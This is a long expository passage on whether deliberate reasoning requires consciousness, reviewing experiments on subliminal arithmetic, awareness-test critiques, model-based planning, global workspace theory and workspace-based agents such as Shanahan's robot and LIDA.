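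Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, repeated this study with three times as many trials per person. They adjusted the display for each participant so that the hidden words and digits were as strong as possible without becoming visible. They tested 269 people and kept 126. Of those they dropped, 74 had done better than chance on a test of whether they could see the hidden material. The 126 showed no sign of having added the digits. A second experiment kept closer to the original procedure, in case the extra questions about visibility had changed how people approached the task, and also found no sign of addition.

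Researchers still publish positive results. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reports that people register whether two hidden digits fall on the same side of 5, and that this affects how they judge a visible pair. If the result holds up, it shows that people can combine two unseen digits. But participants made the same judgement about visible pairs throughout the experiment, so they may have applied a well-rehearsed comparison to the hidden digits automatically. They didn't have to choose a procedure or use the result of one step in the next.

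### Two steps in a row

Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene tested this passing of results in 2009. They asked people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than 5. If the digit was 4 and the instruction was to add, the intermediate result was 6 and the answer was "larger". According to Tal and Mudrik's summary, when a mask hid the digit, people could perform a single operation on it but could not chain that operation to another.

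This is what we would expect if Shea and Frith are right that deliberation may consist of automatic steps joined by conscious results. Each step can run on hidden material, but its result then doesn't reach the next step.

People chained the two steps imperfectly even when they could see the digit. They seemed to start the comparison before finishing the addition, at first comparing the original digit with 5. When they saw a 4, they therefore leaned towards "smaller" before the sum, 6, led them towards "larger". Finishing the first step before starting the second takes some effort.

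Here too, though, the mask weakened the signal, and errors accumulate along a chain. Suppose each step has two possible results and is right 60% of the time, and two wrong steps cancel out. A two-step chain is then right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of trials, which is very hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. People might therefore be able to chain unconscious steps, but too inaccurately for this experiment to detect.

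People can do some tasks that involve several items they don't consciously see. *Book Summary* describes an experiment in which people were shown five masked arrows one after another and had to guess which way most of them had pointed. They felt that they were guessing at random but did clearly better than chance. This task only requires the brain to repeat the same step, adding each arrow to a running total.

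### Holding an unseen pattern in mind

Planning requires remembering one option while considering another. In 2011, David Soto and his colleagues reported that people can remember something they never consciously saw. They flashed a masked patch of stripes, waited a few seconds, showed a visible patch, and asked which way the second was tilted compared with the first. People did better than chance even on trials where they said they had not seen the first patch at all, and even when another visible patch appeared during the wait.

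Timo Stein, Daniel Kaiser and Guido Hesselmann suggested a simpler explanation in 2016. A person who sees nothing may still be unconsciously influenced to guess that the stripes leaned left, and may then consciously remember the guess. The later replication that Soto joined did not settle the matter.

For planning, it matters more whether people can manipulate the stored item. Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and others tested this in 2019 by asking people to mentally rotate the position of a briefly flashed target. People gave the rotated position more often than chance would allow, even when they said they had not seen the target. But brain recordings during the rotation showed the signs that usually accompany conscious processing, and contained information about the person's guess. The researchers concluded that unconscious memory stores items passively, and that people have to bring them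 to mind consciously before they can manipulate them.

Not everyone will accept brain activity as evidence of consciousness when a person reports seeing nothing, but the result makes it harder to infer unconscious reasoning from behaviour alone, because a person can reason consciously about a guess.

### Choosing while distracted

Dijksterhuis's experiments, which Berger offered as possible cases of unconscious deliberation, let people see the information but keep some of them from consciously thinking about it. In the best-known one, from 2006, people chose between four imaginary cars with 12 features each, after four minutes of either thinking about the choice or solving anagrams. About 60% of the distracted group picked the car with the most good features, compared with about a quarter of those who had thought about it.

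Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues repeated this type of study in 2015 with 399 people, about ten times as many as usual, and found no advantage for the distracted group. They also combined the published experiments in a meta-analysis and found that the reported advantages came from small studies. Small studies are more likely than large ones to show a large effect by chance, and journals are more likely to publish exciting results than dull ones.

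This removes the main reason to think anything useful happens during the anagrams. Something still might, but a remembered first impression is now the simplest explanation.

### How can anyone tell that a person was unaware?

All these experiments depend on showing that people were unaware of something, which is difficult. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that most evidence for unconscious influences on decisions comes from poor tests of awareness. A good test should be reliable, sensitive enough to detect faint knowledge, and given before people forget what they knew. It should also ask about the information that affects their choices.

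A famous gambling experiment shows how broad questions can miss what people know. People draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. *Book Summary* repeats the usual account, in which people's hands begin to sweat before they draw from a bad deck, while they still can't say which decks are bad. But the original experimenters had asked only broad questions about the game. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more specific ones in 2004, people usually knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well.

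Weak tests can lead a whole field to overlook awareness. People find an object faster in a cluttered display if they have seen the same arrangement before, and psychologists have often called this learning unconscious because people failed to recognise the arrangements afterwards. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, cites a meta-analysis of 67 such experiments. None had found significant awareness on its own, but the combined results showed a small, clear amount. The average test had only about a one in five chance of detecting awareness.

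Shanks also criticises the common practice of testing everybody's awareness and then analysing only those who scored at chance. Suppose every participant can see the hidden digit a little, well enough to get 60% right in the long run. On a test with 20 questions, about a quarter of them will get 10 or fewer right through bad luck. The experimenter then classes them as unaware and finds that the digit influenced them, but it did so because they saw it. A test would need more than 200 questions to detect such a person's awareness nine times out of ten.

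This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with an extreme score on one measure tend to have a less extreme score on another. Shanks simulated 200 people with an average priming effect of about 100 milliseconds. Those who scored zero or below on the awareness measure still averaged 64 milliseconds. *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* applies a similar argument to memory experiments, where researchers select the items that people failed to recognise.

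Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) question another standard inference, that people process a masked number unconsciously if they can't say what it was but it still affects their response times. An experimenter can detect a tiny average difference in response times by pooling thousands of trials, even if each response time reveals almost nothing about the number. Asking people to name the number tests how much they know on each trial, so a fair comparison would test how much each response time reveals. In Sklar's subtraction data, someone who used the response times to guess whether the number matched the hidden sum would have been right only 51% to 53% of the time.

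Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) reply in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* that Shanks overestimated how much of the evidence his objection can explain. His side answered in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, a title that suggests the two sides had moved little towards agreement.

One of the defenders' better points is that even a good awareness test will look unreliable if nobody in the group can see the stimulus. Everyone is then guessing, so their scores differ only by luck. This could explain the inconsistency critics find when they compare scores on one half of a test with scores on the other. Researchers have also developed methods that estimate how large an effect regression to the mean could produce in a dataset and compare it with the effect found. When its developers applied one such method to five published positive effects,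 two passed. Nearly all of them failed under stricter methods, partly because these methods left too few people to analyse.

Strict tests of awareness can also err, by excluding real cases of unconscious processing along with the false ones. A test that treats any success above chance as awareness would count blindsight patients as aware of lines they say they can't see.

These problems are less of a concern for the failed replications. Misclassifying aware people as unaware should produce a false effect, but Tal and Mudrik excluded more than half of their participants and still found no effect.

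### Does planning depend on knowing the rules?

Researchers can also leave everything visible and test whether people who can't state the rules of a task can still plan in it. They often use the two-step task, which separates two kinds of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever has been rewarded, as in the Q-learning rule from the last section. A model-based learner keeps a model of what each action leads to and uses it to work out the action's value.

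Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) used a simple version of the task. A person first chooses between an upper and a lower circle. One of two side circles then lights up, the person selects it, and it sometimes pays a coin. For half of the participants, "up" leads to the left circle 80% of the time and to the right circle 20% of the time, and "down" does the reverse. One side often pays better than the other, and the better side changes from time to time. In the original task, which *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes, people also make a second choice.

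The telling trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose a person expects each side to pay 40% of the time, chooses "up", happens to land on the right, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose "up" again. A model-based learner instead raises the estimate for the right side, say to 60%, and calculates:

- Value of "up": 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44
- Value of "down": 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56

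The model-based learner therefore switches to "down", even though "up" has just won.

Castro-Rodrigues and Akam told their volunteers nothing about this structure. In the first 300 trials, people mostly repeated choices that had been rewarded. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 healthy volunteers showed clear signs of using a model. The experimenters then explained the structure to 41 of the other 57. In the next 300 trials, 21 of those 41 became model-based, compared with 1 of the 16 who heard no explanation.

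A slower version of the task with enforced pauses gave a similar result, with 3 out of 20 people using a model before they heard the explanation. This suggests that haste wasn't the reason for the first result, even though those volunteers could go as fast as they liked. The explanation also helped people with obsessive-compulsive disorder about as much as it helped healthy volunteers, although those with the disorder had learned less of the structure from experience.

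For most people, conscious knowledge of the rules made a large difference to whether they planned. Model-based choice also behaves like deliberation when people have to divide their attention. In 2013, Ross Otto and his colleagues found that a demanding second task pushed people towards model-free choices. Both findings fit the claim that whatever is deliberate is conscious, but they don't prove it. The ten who worked out a model by themselves might have used it without being able to describe it, and the explanation may also have motivated people to try harder. Knowing the rules wasn't enough either, as about half of those who heard them still didn't clearly use a model.

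The same volunteers did learn something about the structure from the start, as their reaction times showed. In the first 300 trials, they took about 399 milliseconds to press the key for the side circle after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one. They were preparing for the circle that usually came next, but choosing as if they didn't know which one it would be. Castro-Rodrigues and Akam conclude that the motor system learned to predict the next step before people used those predictions to choose.

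The key presses show only that people didn't use what they had learned when they chose, not that the knowledge was unconscious. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* reports a similar result in a classic version of the task. People's mouse movements showed that they often knew which screen was coming, although they didn't use this knowledge in their choices. The paper cites other research showing that most people can describe the structure at the end of the experiment. They may have seen little point in using it, because planning hardly increases the winnings in that version.

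Choices in the two-step task could look planned even when they aren't. Someone could learn the rule "after a win on a rare transition, switch" and follow it without calculating any values. In LeCun's terms, that would be a Mode 1 policy that consults the short-term memory. If people made seemingly model-based choices without awareness of the task's structure, researchers would still have to rule out such a shortcut before calling those choices unconscious planning.

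### Prediction and search

Mode 2 combines prediction with search, and the evidence that these can happen unconsciously is very uneven. Unconscious prediction is well established for tasks people have practiced a lot. The hand experiments use strong, everyday signals instead of faint masked ones, and their results don't depend on selecting people who happened to fail an awareness test. The motor system has also learned from a lifetime of reaching which information matters, so it doesn't need to combine facts in a new way.

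Searching through new material is different because the person has to choose operations that practice hasn't already linked, keep each result for the next step, and compare where the alternatives lead. When experimenters have kept the material out of people's awareness, people have failed to chain two operations, and reports of longer unconscious calculations have proved fragile.

Nearly all these experiments hide the problem itself, so they test whether people can deliberate about things they haven't seen. They leave largely unexplored whether a person who is fully conscious of the problem could search through the options unconsciously and become aware only of the answer. The distraction experiments tested this and found no dependable effect, but choosing between cars from a list of features doesn't require much looking ahead. A better test would give people an unfamiliar maze, occupy them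 with something else, and check whether they later knew a route that they could not have found by habit or at a glance. There is good evidence that drivers can correct a sideways drift without noticing, but not yet that they can compare two unfamiliar routes unconsciously.

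## What do workspace theorists say about effort, routine and conscious access?

Workspace theorists have an explanation for why drivers might correct a drift unconsciously but not compare two unfamiliar routes. Practice has already connected the brain circuits that steering needs. No ready-made chain of circuits compares the two routes, so the brain needs the workspace to pass information between circuits that don't normally exchange it.

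Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, traces the idea that effort and consciousness go together to the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that in "rapid, automatic, habitual action" consciousness "sinks to a minimum". In another lecture from the same course, *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient*, Dehaene (2026) describes conscious computations as slow and serial and identifies them with Kahneman's System 2. His examples of System 1 are recognising a face and comparing two numbers, which people do without being able to observe how. This closely resembles the pairing of reactive modes with unconscious processing and planning modes with conscious processing, but the theorists' own models and experiments support one half of that pairing considerably more strongly than the other.

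### A model of mental effort

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) tried to explain why some tasks take conscious effort and others don't. They simulated a small network and gave it the Stroop task, in which reading the word is easy and naming the ink colour is hard.

The network has four specialised processor units that respond to colour words, four that respond to ink colours, and four that produce the names. Each word and each colour has a direct connection to its name, and the connections from words are stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. The workspace units have no fixed job. They connect to one another and, partly at random, to the processors. Only one pattern of workspace activity can last at a time.

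The workspace acts on the processors like a volume control:

`activity = sigmoid(input × F(signal from the workspace))`

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. `F` is 1 when there is no signal from the workspace, rises towards 2 when the signal is positive, and falls towards 0 when it is negative. Suppose the word "red" gives its unit an input of 3, and the blue ink gives its unit 2. Without a workspace signal, the network answers "red". If the workspace multiplies the first input by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, they become 1.5 and 3, and the network answers "blue".

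The network has to find this setting by itself. After each answer it receives a reward `R`, which is +1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, and it adjusts its connections:

`change = rate × R × sender × (2 × receiver - 1)`

After a correct answer, a connection from an active unit gets stronger if the receiving unit was more than half active, and weaker if it was less than half active. After a wrong answer, the opposite happens.

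Errors also have two faster effects. They temporarily halve the connections between the workspace units that were active, so the failed pattern tends to break up. They also raise a vigilance signal that boosts the whole workspace. Each error moves vigilance halfway to its maximum of 1, and each correct answer lowers it by a tenth. If vigilance is 0.2, one error raises it to 0.6, and ten correct answers in a row bring it back to about 0.2.

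In a run of 200 trials, the experimenters switched the network to the hard task without warning after trial 20.

| Stage | The network's answers | Workspace activity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Correct | Not needed |
| First hard trials | Wrong, because it keeps reading the word | Starts suddenly |
| Search, for about 30 trials | Mixed | Changes from trial to trial, partly at random |
| Effortful performance | Correct, unless workspace activity lapses | High, even when word and ink agree |
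| Growing routine | Correct for longer and longer stretches | Fades, but returns strongly after an error |

The task becomes routine because the learning rule gradually strengthens the direct connections from ink colours to names and weakens those from words, until the processors can do the task without the workspace. This is a bit like compiling a plan into a policy, since a fast path replaces a slow one. But these changes probably make the network worse at reading, whereas a person who practises naming ink colours can still read.

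The search in this model is also quite different from Mode 2. The network tests a workspace pattern by giving a real answer, which is then rewarded or not, rather than by predicting the result beforehand. In LeCun's terms, this is closer to improving a Mode 1 policy by trial and error. The model therefore links workspace activity to novelty, effort and mistakes, but not to planning. Dehaene and Changeux had simulated planning a year earlier, using the Tower of London puzzle, but the 1998 paper leaves combining the two models for later.

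It also shows that the workspace can be necessary even for an easy choice. When the network had to wait before naming a plain patch of colour, it needed the workspace to keep the colour active after the patch had gone.

Dehaene and colleagues limit their model to effortful tasks and don't offer it as a complete account of a conscious workspace. This limit matters when interpreting the simulated workspace, which is inactive during easy tasks. A person who names a patch of colour without effort still sees the colour and can talk about it afterwards. If workspace activity is what makes a content conscious, the person's workspace must be active at that moment, even though the simulated one isn't.

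Brain scans support the model's prediction about practice. Dehaene and Naccache describe a 1994 study by Marcus Raichle and his colleagues in which people had to come up with verbs. Parts of the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, a region that also responds to errors, were active at first. The activity vanished once people had practised and returned as soon as they were given new items. This shows that practice reduces the need for control, but it doesn't show that practised people stop being conscious of the words.

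### Three things that seem to need consciousness

In their 2001 paper, Dehaene and Naccache suggested that three kinds of mental operation require consciousness. They called this part of the paper speculative, because few experiments had addressed the question.

**Holding information over time.** In a 1960 experiment, George Sperling briefly showed people an array of letters. Within a few seconds, they could report only the letters they had attended to. Hidden words and digits also lose their influence within a few hundred milliseconds.

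A more surprising example is that a quick reach can be unaffected by a visual illusion, as with the hollow mask. If one of two equally long objects looks shorter than the other, people who reach for it at once still open their fingers to roughly the correct width. But if they have to wait briefly after the object disappears, their grip starts to match the size it appeared to be, apparently because the accurate estimate doesn't last and the conscious one replaces it.

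Dehaene and Naccache now recommend trace conditioning as a test of this first item. In the usual version for humans, a person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in the eye, and after enough repetitions blinks at the tone. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people can learn this without conscious access if the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. If the tone stops a second or two before the puff, they need conscious access, because the brain has to keep the tone active across the gap.

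The evidence is less direct than this summary suggests. In the 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire that they cite, everyone could hear the tones. The people who learned across the gap were those who could later say how the tones and puffs were related. This shows awareness of a rule, whereas the theory is about access to the tone. People might also have noticed the rule because they had started to blink. A more direct test would make the tone inaudible on some trials and check whether learning failed only when there was a gap.

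**Combining operations in a new way.** Philip Merikle and his colleagues showed people the word GREEN or RED, followed by a string of symbols in one of those colours, and asked them to name the symbols' colour. The word and the colour disagreed in 75% of trials. People who could see the word learned to expect the other colour, and became faster when the two disagreed than when they matched. When a mask hid the word, people were slower on mismatches, as in the ordinary Stroop task. The hidden word affected them, but they couldn't use it to predict the colour.

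From results like this, Dehaene and Naccache tentatively conclude that people can't unconsciously plan a new strategy, evaluate it, control how they carry it out or correct its errors. This is the closest they come in the paper to claiming that whatever is deliberate is conscious. They make an exception for practised skills such as driving, but a driver who no longer controls each movement consciously may still be conscious of the road.

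**Acting on one's own initiative.** When an experimenter asks, some people with blindsight can point accurately at objects they say they can't see, but they never reach for those objects spontaneously. This seems the weakest of the three examples, because people have no reason to reach for something they believe isn't there. Berger made the same point about people who don't know that they have seen a word.

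Dehaene and Naccache describe a conscious decision process that is very close to Mode 2. A person sets a goal, examines several courses of action one after another, and evaluates their likely outcomes internally. They suggest that animals benefit from simulating actions because it is safer and takes less energy than trying them out. LeCun gives much the same reason for having a world model. But Dehaene and Naccache present this process as one kind of voluntary decision, found mostly in humans, and not as the workspace's only function.

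### Conscious instructions and unconscious execution

The theory also predicts that people can carry out a new task unconsciously once they have consciously prepared for it. In one experiment by Dehaene, Naccache and their colleagues, people had to press a button with the right hand if a digit was larger than 5 and with the left if it was smaller. A digit they couldn't see, shown just before the visible one, activated the motor cortex for the hand that the rule assigned to it. People had adopted this arbitrary rule only because the experimenters told them to.

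The 2001 paper predicts that an unseen stimulus can't select which procedure the brain applies next. Tal and Mudrik didn't find anyone following a hidden instruction to add, which fits this prediction.

But Simon van Gaal and others have reported that hidden stimuli can slightly affect whether people hold back a response or switch tasks. Dehaene replies that these effects are minuscule, and that a small, brief activation of the prefrontal cortex, which he calls a failed ignition, could explain them. He may be right, but this explanation gives up part of the original prediction he and Naccache made in 2001, that any stimulus in contact with the workspace for long enough to change the brain's top-down control should be reportable. If a stimulus can change that control a little through contact too brief to make it reportable, the limit on unconscious control is a matter of degree.

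Dehaene also warns against equating "unconscious" with "automatic and independent of attention". In a 2002 experiment he ran with Naccache and Blandin, attention changed how much a hidden stimulus influenced people. Unconscious processing can therefore depend on what a person is consciously trying to do.

### Availability and self-monitoring

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider divide conscious processing into two abilities, C1 and C2. These are the two types of consciousness LeCun mentions in his paper.

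Dehaene and Naccache define C1 as global availability, meaning that a system can select a piece of information for deeper, flexible processing. C2 is self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about oneself and use it in reasoning. Everything else, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, is C0. A driver who notices the fuel light needs only C1. She also uses C2 if she takes into account that she usually overestimates how far she can get on a nearly empty tank.

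The 2017 paper illustrates C1 with a thirsty elephant that walks straight to a distant water hole. To do this, the elephant has to combine what it perceives with what it remembers, choose a destination and stick to it. Planning is clearly one of the main uses the three researchers see for C1. But their definition requires only that information be available for flexible use, and the fuel light meets that requirement before the driver has made any plan.

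C2 is harder to match with deliberation, because some self-monitoring seems to happen without access. In a 2013 study led by Lucie Charles, people judged whether a masked digit was larger or smaller than 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had made a mistake. About 80 milliseconds after a mistake, the brain usually produces an electrical signal called the error-related negativity. In the study, this signal appeared only when people had seen the digit, but they could still judge better than chance whether their answer was right when they hadn't seen it.

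Dehaene explains this by supposing that a visible digit produces both an intended response and an actual one, which the brain can compare. After an unseen digit, there is an action but no conscious intention, and the person has only a hunch about whether it was right. Charles and her colleagues later detected the correct response in people's brain activity even while the people were pressing the wrong key. This supports the idea of a comparison, at least for digits people saw.

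### The "division of labor"

In 2026, Dehaene and Naccache applied these ideas to Claude, a language model in which researchers had found a set of internal representations that resembles a workspace. They wrote that deliberate reasoning takes place inside this space and automatic processes outside it. In their view, this matches "the conscious/unconscious division of labor that we documented in humans".

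This is probably the strongest endorsement of the pairing by leading workspace theorists. But neither of the two human studies they cite for it included a planning task. The study in which hidden digits activated the motor cortex shows that a simple, prepared response can begin without conscious access. Charles's study of mistakes shows that one signal of error detection depends on conscious access.

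Charles's participants also compared digits with 5, the kind of process Dehaene assigns to System 1. When they saw the digit, they were automatically comparing something they were conscious of. Shea and Frith call this Type 1 processing, and it doesn't fit a strict division between conscious deliberation and unconscious automatic processes. These studies support a narrower division between operations that can run without conscious access and operations that can't.

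### Access to a digit or a vowel

The theory's main experiments on ignition hardly involve deliberation. In 2007, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and followed it with a mask after a delay of 16 to 100 milliseconds. The early brain response grew steadily as the delay increased. The later response, including the P3 wave, rose steeply at about the delay where people began to report seeing the digit. Participants had to answer questions about the digit, but they didn't have to weigh options or reason in steps.

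Dehaene (2026), in *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, describes a 2021 experiment in which Claire Sergent and her colleagues did not even ask participants questions. They played people a vowel hidden in noise, varied how loud it was relative to the noise, and looked for a sign of ignition in how much the brain's response varied from one trial to the next.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose ignition adds 10 units of activity whenever it happens, and happens on a fraction `p` of trials. The variance it adds is:

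`variance = 10² × p × (1 - p)`

The variance across trials is 9 for a faint vowel that ignites activity on one trial in ten. It rises to 25 at the threshold, where ignition happens half the time, and is 0 for a vowel so loud that ignition always happens. If activity simply increased with loudness, we would have no reason to expect this peak at the threshold.

Sergent found the peak about 400 milliseconds after the vowel. When people only listened, without having to respond, the late brain waves changed dramatically and the P3 disappeared, but the variability remained in the same late period. Ignition therefore doesn't seem to depend on making a decision about the sound. This assumes that the variability means the same thing when people don't report what they heard as when they do. Some of the passive listeners may also have been thinking about the vowels, although the task didn't require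 it.

Kouider and his colleagues flashed masked faces at five-month-old babies. They recorded a late, sudden brain response once the faces lasted about 100 milliseconds, which was long enough for the babies to turn towards them. The response took roughly three times as long to appear as it does in adults. If it indicates conscious access, that access seems unlikely to depend on deliberate reasoning.

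In simulations of the workspace, activity sometimes ignites even without a stimulus, which Dehaene compares to James's stream of consciousness. A song that comes into a driver's head on the motorway would be an example of conscious access that doesn't solve a problem.

Dehaene predicts that ignition occurs whenever a person consciously perceives something, and that it lasts longer if the person also has to process it consciously. On this account, reasoning uses the workspace more than perceiving does, but consciously perceiving something is enough for it to enter the workspace.

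### How secure is ignition?

Seen and unseen stimuli differ less sharply than the term "ignition" implies. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016) showed people a faint grid of lines and asked them to compare its angle with a second grid's. When people said they hadn't seen the first grid, they still answered correctly 58% of the time. Unseen grids also went through almost all the same processing stages as seen ones, but the activity was weaker and shorter. Dehaene now says the all-or-none separation between conscious and unconscious trials is only a first approximation, though he still thinks the two diverge quickly.

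A larger challenge came from an experiment that the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible pictures, such as faces and objects, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The workspace theorists expected ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because the person's conscious experience changes both times.

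The results were mixed. Frontal areas did carry information about the type of picture, and their activity synchronised with that of early visual areas depending on the picture. But ignition generally didn't occur when the picture disappeared. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some things people presumably saw, such as which way a face was turned. The rival theory also failed an important test, because the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain.

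This result is evidence against the idea that every change in what a person is conscious of sets off a new ignition. It doesn't overturn the difference between seen and unseen digits, because every picture in this experiment was visible. A workspace theorist could reply that people paid no attention to the disappearance, or that access needn't last as long as the picture does. Dehaene makes the second point in his lectures. But the theorists had agreed to the prediction beforehand, so the result should lower confidence in ignition as a general sign of access.

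The case for access without planning depends only partly on ignition. People can report that they saw a face even if they did nothing with it, and being able to report it is enough for access. If ignition turned out to occur only when people process content further, it would be a poor measure of access, but the face would still have been accessible.

### What can stay unconscious in reasoning

Baars, who first proposed the theory, allowed that much of the work in problem-solving can be unconscious. In his 1988 book, *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, he describes a common sequence in which a person is conscious of a problem, unconscious processes work on it, and the person then becomes conscious of an answer. This often happens when someone tries to remember a name. Broadcasting the problem through the workspace recruits any specialised processes that can help, and the person doesn't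 have to be conscious of what those processes do.

Dehaene and Naccache make a similar point with the example of multiplying 32 by 47. People are conscious of the goal and main steps, such as multiplying 2 by 7, but not of how they arrive at 14. This unconscious processing is brief and well practised. Baars's sequence might allow for much longer unconscious processing, in which someone puts a problem aside and the solution comes to them later, but the distraction experiments produced no reliable evidence of this.

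Baars also argued that unconscious "contexts" shape what people are conscious of. Contexts include expectations and goals that a person isn't currently thinking about. Someone reading about a river will understand "bank" as the edge of the water, probably without noticing that the word has another meaning. Similarly, a driver who has decided to leave the motorway at the next exit may stop thinking about that decision while it still influences which signs she notices. She may have needed conscious access to make the decision, but she doesn't need to keep it in mind for it to guide her.

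Workspace theory therefore supports a limited version of the claim that whatever is deliberate is conscious. To reason through a new combination of steps, people need access to the problem and to the results they pass from one step to the next, but not to the operations that produce those results. The theory doesn't support the claim that access occurs only in reasoning, or that whatever is automatic is unconscious. For example, a practised driver who sees a red light has it in her workspace even if she brakes out of habit.

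## How do designs with a workspace divide reactions from plans?

Anyone who builds an agent with a workspace has to decide which actions require a broadcast, and Baars's theory leaves some freedom in that choice. One designer used the workspace only for planning and let reactions bypass it, while another team made most reactions depend on a broadcast too.

### A robot that imagines turning

*A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) describes a simulated robot with two loops. The outer loop links the camera to the wheels and produces reactions. The inner loop, which includes the workspace, predicts what the robot would see after an action and treats the prediction as a new image. The design combines Baars's global workspace theory with the "simulation hypothesis", which holds that thinking is interacting with the world in imagination.

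In the test, the robot faces a green cylinder, with a red one to its right and a blue one to its left, both outside the camera's narrow view. A training script has already taught the robot to favour turning right when it sees green. The script has also taught it what each turn leads to, and has linked red to punishment and blue to reward. Shanahan compares the set-up to a 1949 experiment by Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman, in which rats seemed to think ahead.

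The robot chooses a turn in five steps:

1. One part of the controller recommends turning right and another recommends turning left. Each recommendation has a strength, called its salience. Turning right is stronger but still below the threshold for action, so the controller holds it back.
2. The green image enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to several areas that store associations. One of them supplies the expected result of turning right, and this red image replaces the green one in the workspace.
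3. The red image activates "punish" neurons, which lower the salience of turning right. Turning left is now the strongest candidate.
4. The controller reloads the green image and rehearses turning left. A blue image enters the workspace and activates "reward" neurons.
5. The salience of turning left rises above the threshold, and the robot turns until it sees the blue cylinder.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the right turn starts with a salience of 0.6 and the left turn with 0.4. The imagined red cylinder might lower "right" to 0.1, and the imagined blue one might raise "left" to 0.9, which is above the threshold. The workspace only changes the salience of actions that the outer loop has already proposed, and never issues a command itself.

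The episode took 23 update cycles, or about 17 seconds on Shanahan's computer. Like Mode 2, the inner loop predicts results and evaluates them before the robot moves. But it rehearses one option at a time, and Shanahan admits that it ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and can backtrack only crudely.

Shanahan calls the processing of whatever the workspace broadcasts "conscious" and all other processing in the controller "non-conscious". He keeps the quotation marks because the robot and its surroundings are so simple. Planning happens inside the workspace and reacting outside it, so the two modes seem to match conscious and non-conscious processing cleanly. However, he says in a footnote that he used the workspace only for deliberation. He left out another role it has in Baars's theory, assembling a quick response to a new situation.

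Even in this robot, every new image goes to the workspace, whether or not there is anything to rehearse. If turning right had been salient enough from the start, the robot would have turned at once, without needing a broadcast from the workspace. The workspace could still have broadcast the image of the green cylinder to the rest of the system.

### Most reactions in LIDA follow a broadcast

*LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2013) describes a much broader model of the mind, which broadcasts something in every "cognitive cycle". A cycle takes a few tenths of a second, and because cycles overlap, LIDA can run five to ten per second. LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors and corresponded with them by e-mail.

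Each LIDA cycle starts by updating a model of the current situation from the senses and memory. Small programs called attention codelets search this model, each for its own kind of content, such as a sudden movement. Their findings compete, and the global workspace broadcasts the winner. The broadcast activates stored "schemes", each of which links a situation and an action to an expected result. LIDA then selects one action from the matching schemes, favouring actions that have worked before and that lead towards a current goal.

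If nothing striking happens for a while, a timer starts the competition anyway, so LIDA keeps broadcasting even when it has no problem to solve.

The model has four ways of selecting an action, which Franklin and his team illustrate with driving:

- **Consciously mediated:** A driver on a familiar route sees which street she has reached and turns left. She is conscious of the street, but she makes the choice to turn unconsciously.
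- **Deliberative:** She plans a route to the airport, which takes many cycles. Options and objections come to mind along the way.
- **Automatized:** She makes small steering corrections on a straight road. Each action triggers the next without a broadcast.
- **Alarm:** A car cuts in, and she has already braked by the time she becomes conscious of it. The danger signal skips the broadcast and goes straight to the stored schemes.

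In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues match consciously mediated selection to Kahneman's System 1 and deliberative selection to System 2, citing work by Usef Faghihi and others. LIDA's ordinary fast choices, which the tutorial calls "reactive", therefore follow a conscious broadcast. Only alarms and automatized actions can occur without one, and the comparison with Kahneman doesn't cover them.

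This makes LIDA's System 1 very similar to Shea and Frith's Type 1, in which an automatic process works on conscious contents. Alarms and automatized actions are closer to Type 0. But another assumption in LIDA is that significant learning happens only after a broadcast. If so, a driver who now brakes before she is aware of the danger must have learned the reaction from similar dangers she was conscious of. Skora's failure to find learning from hidden symbols fits this assumption.

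LIDA's model of deliberation is based on an idea from William James. Suppose the workspace broadcasts a thirsty agent's thought, "let's have a beer". A timer starts, and if no objection reaches the workspace before it runs out, having a beer becomes a goal. The objection "it's too early" stops the timer, and the reply "it's not that early" restarts it. A competing proposal, such as drinking water, gets its own timer. To prevent an endless argument, the designers suggest shortening the timer at each restart and weakening a proposal each time it comes up.

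An option can therefore win because no objection is raised in time, even if the agent hasn't predicted its results. The 2013 paper describes a mental space in which an agent could try out actions before taking them, but the team had not yet programmed the internal actions this needs. Shanahan's small robot comes closer to Mode 2 in that respect.

Deliberation in LIDA consists of many ordinary cycles. The proposals and objections are conscious, but the selection within each cycle remains unconscious. Franklin and colleagues point out that deliberation uses the same machinery as the fast choices, so the two are not separate systems.

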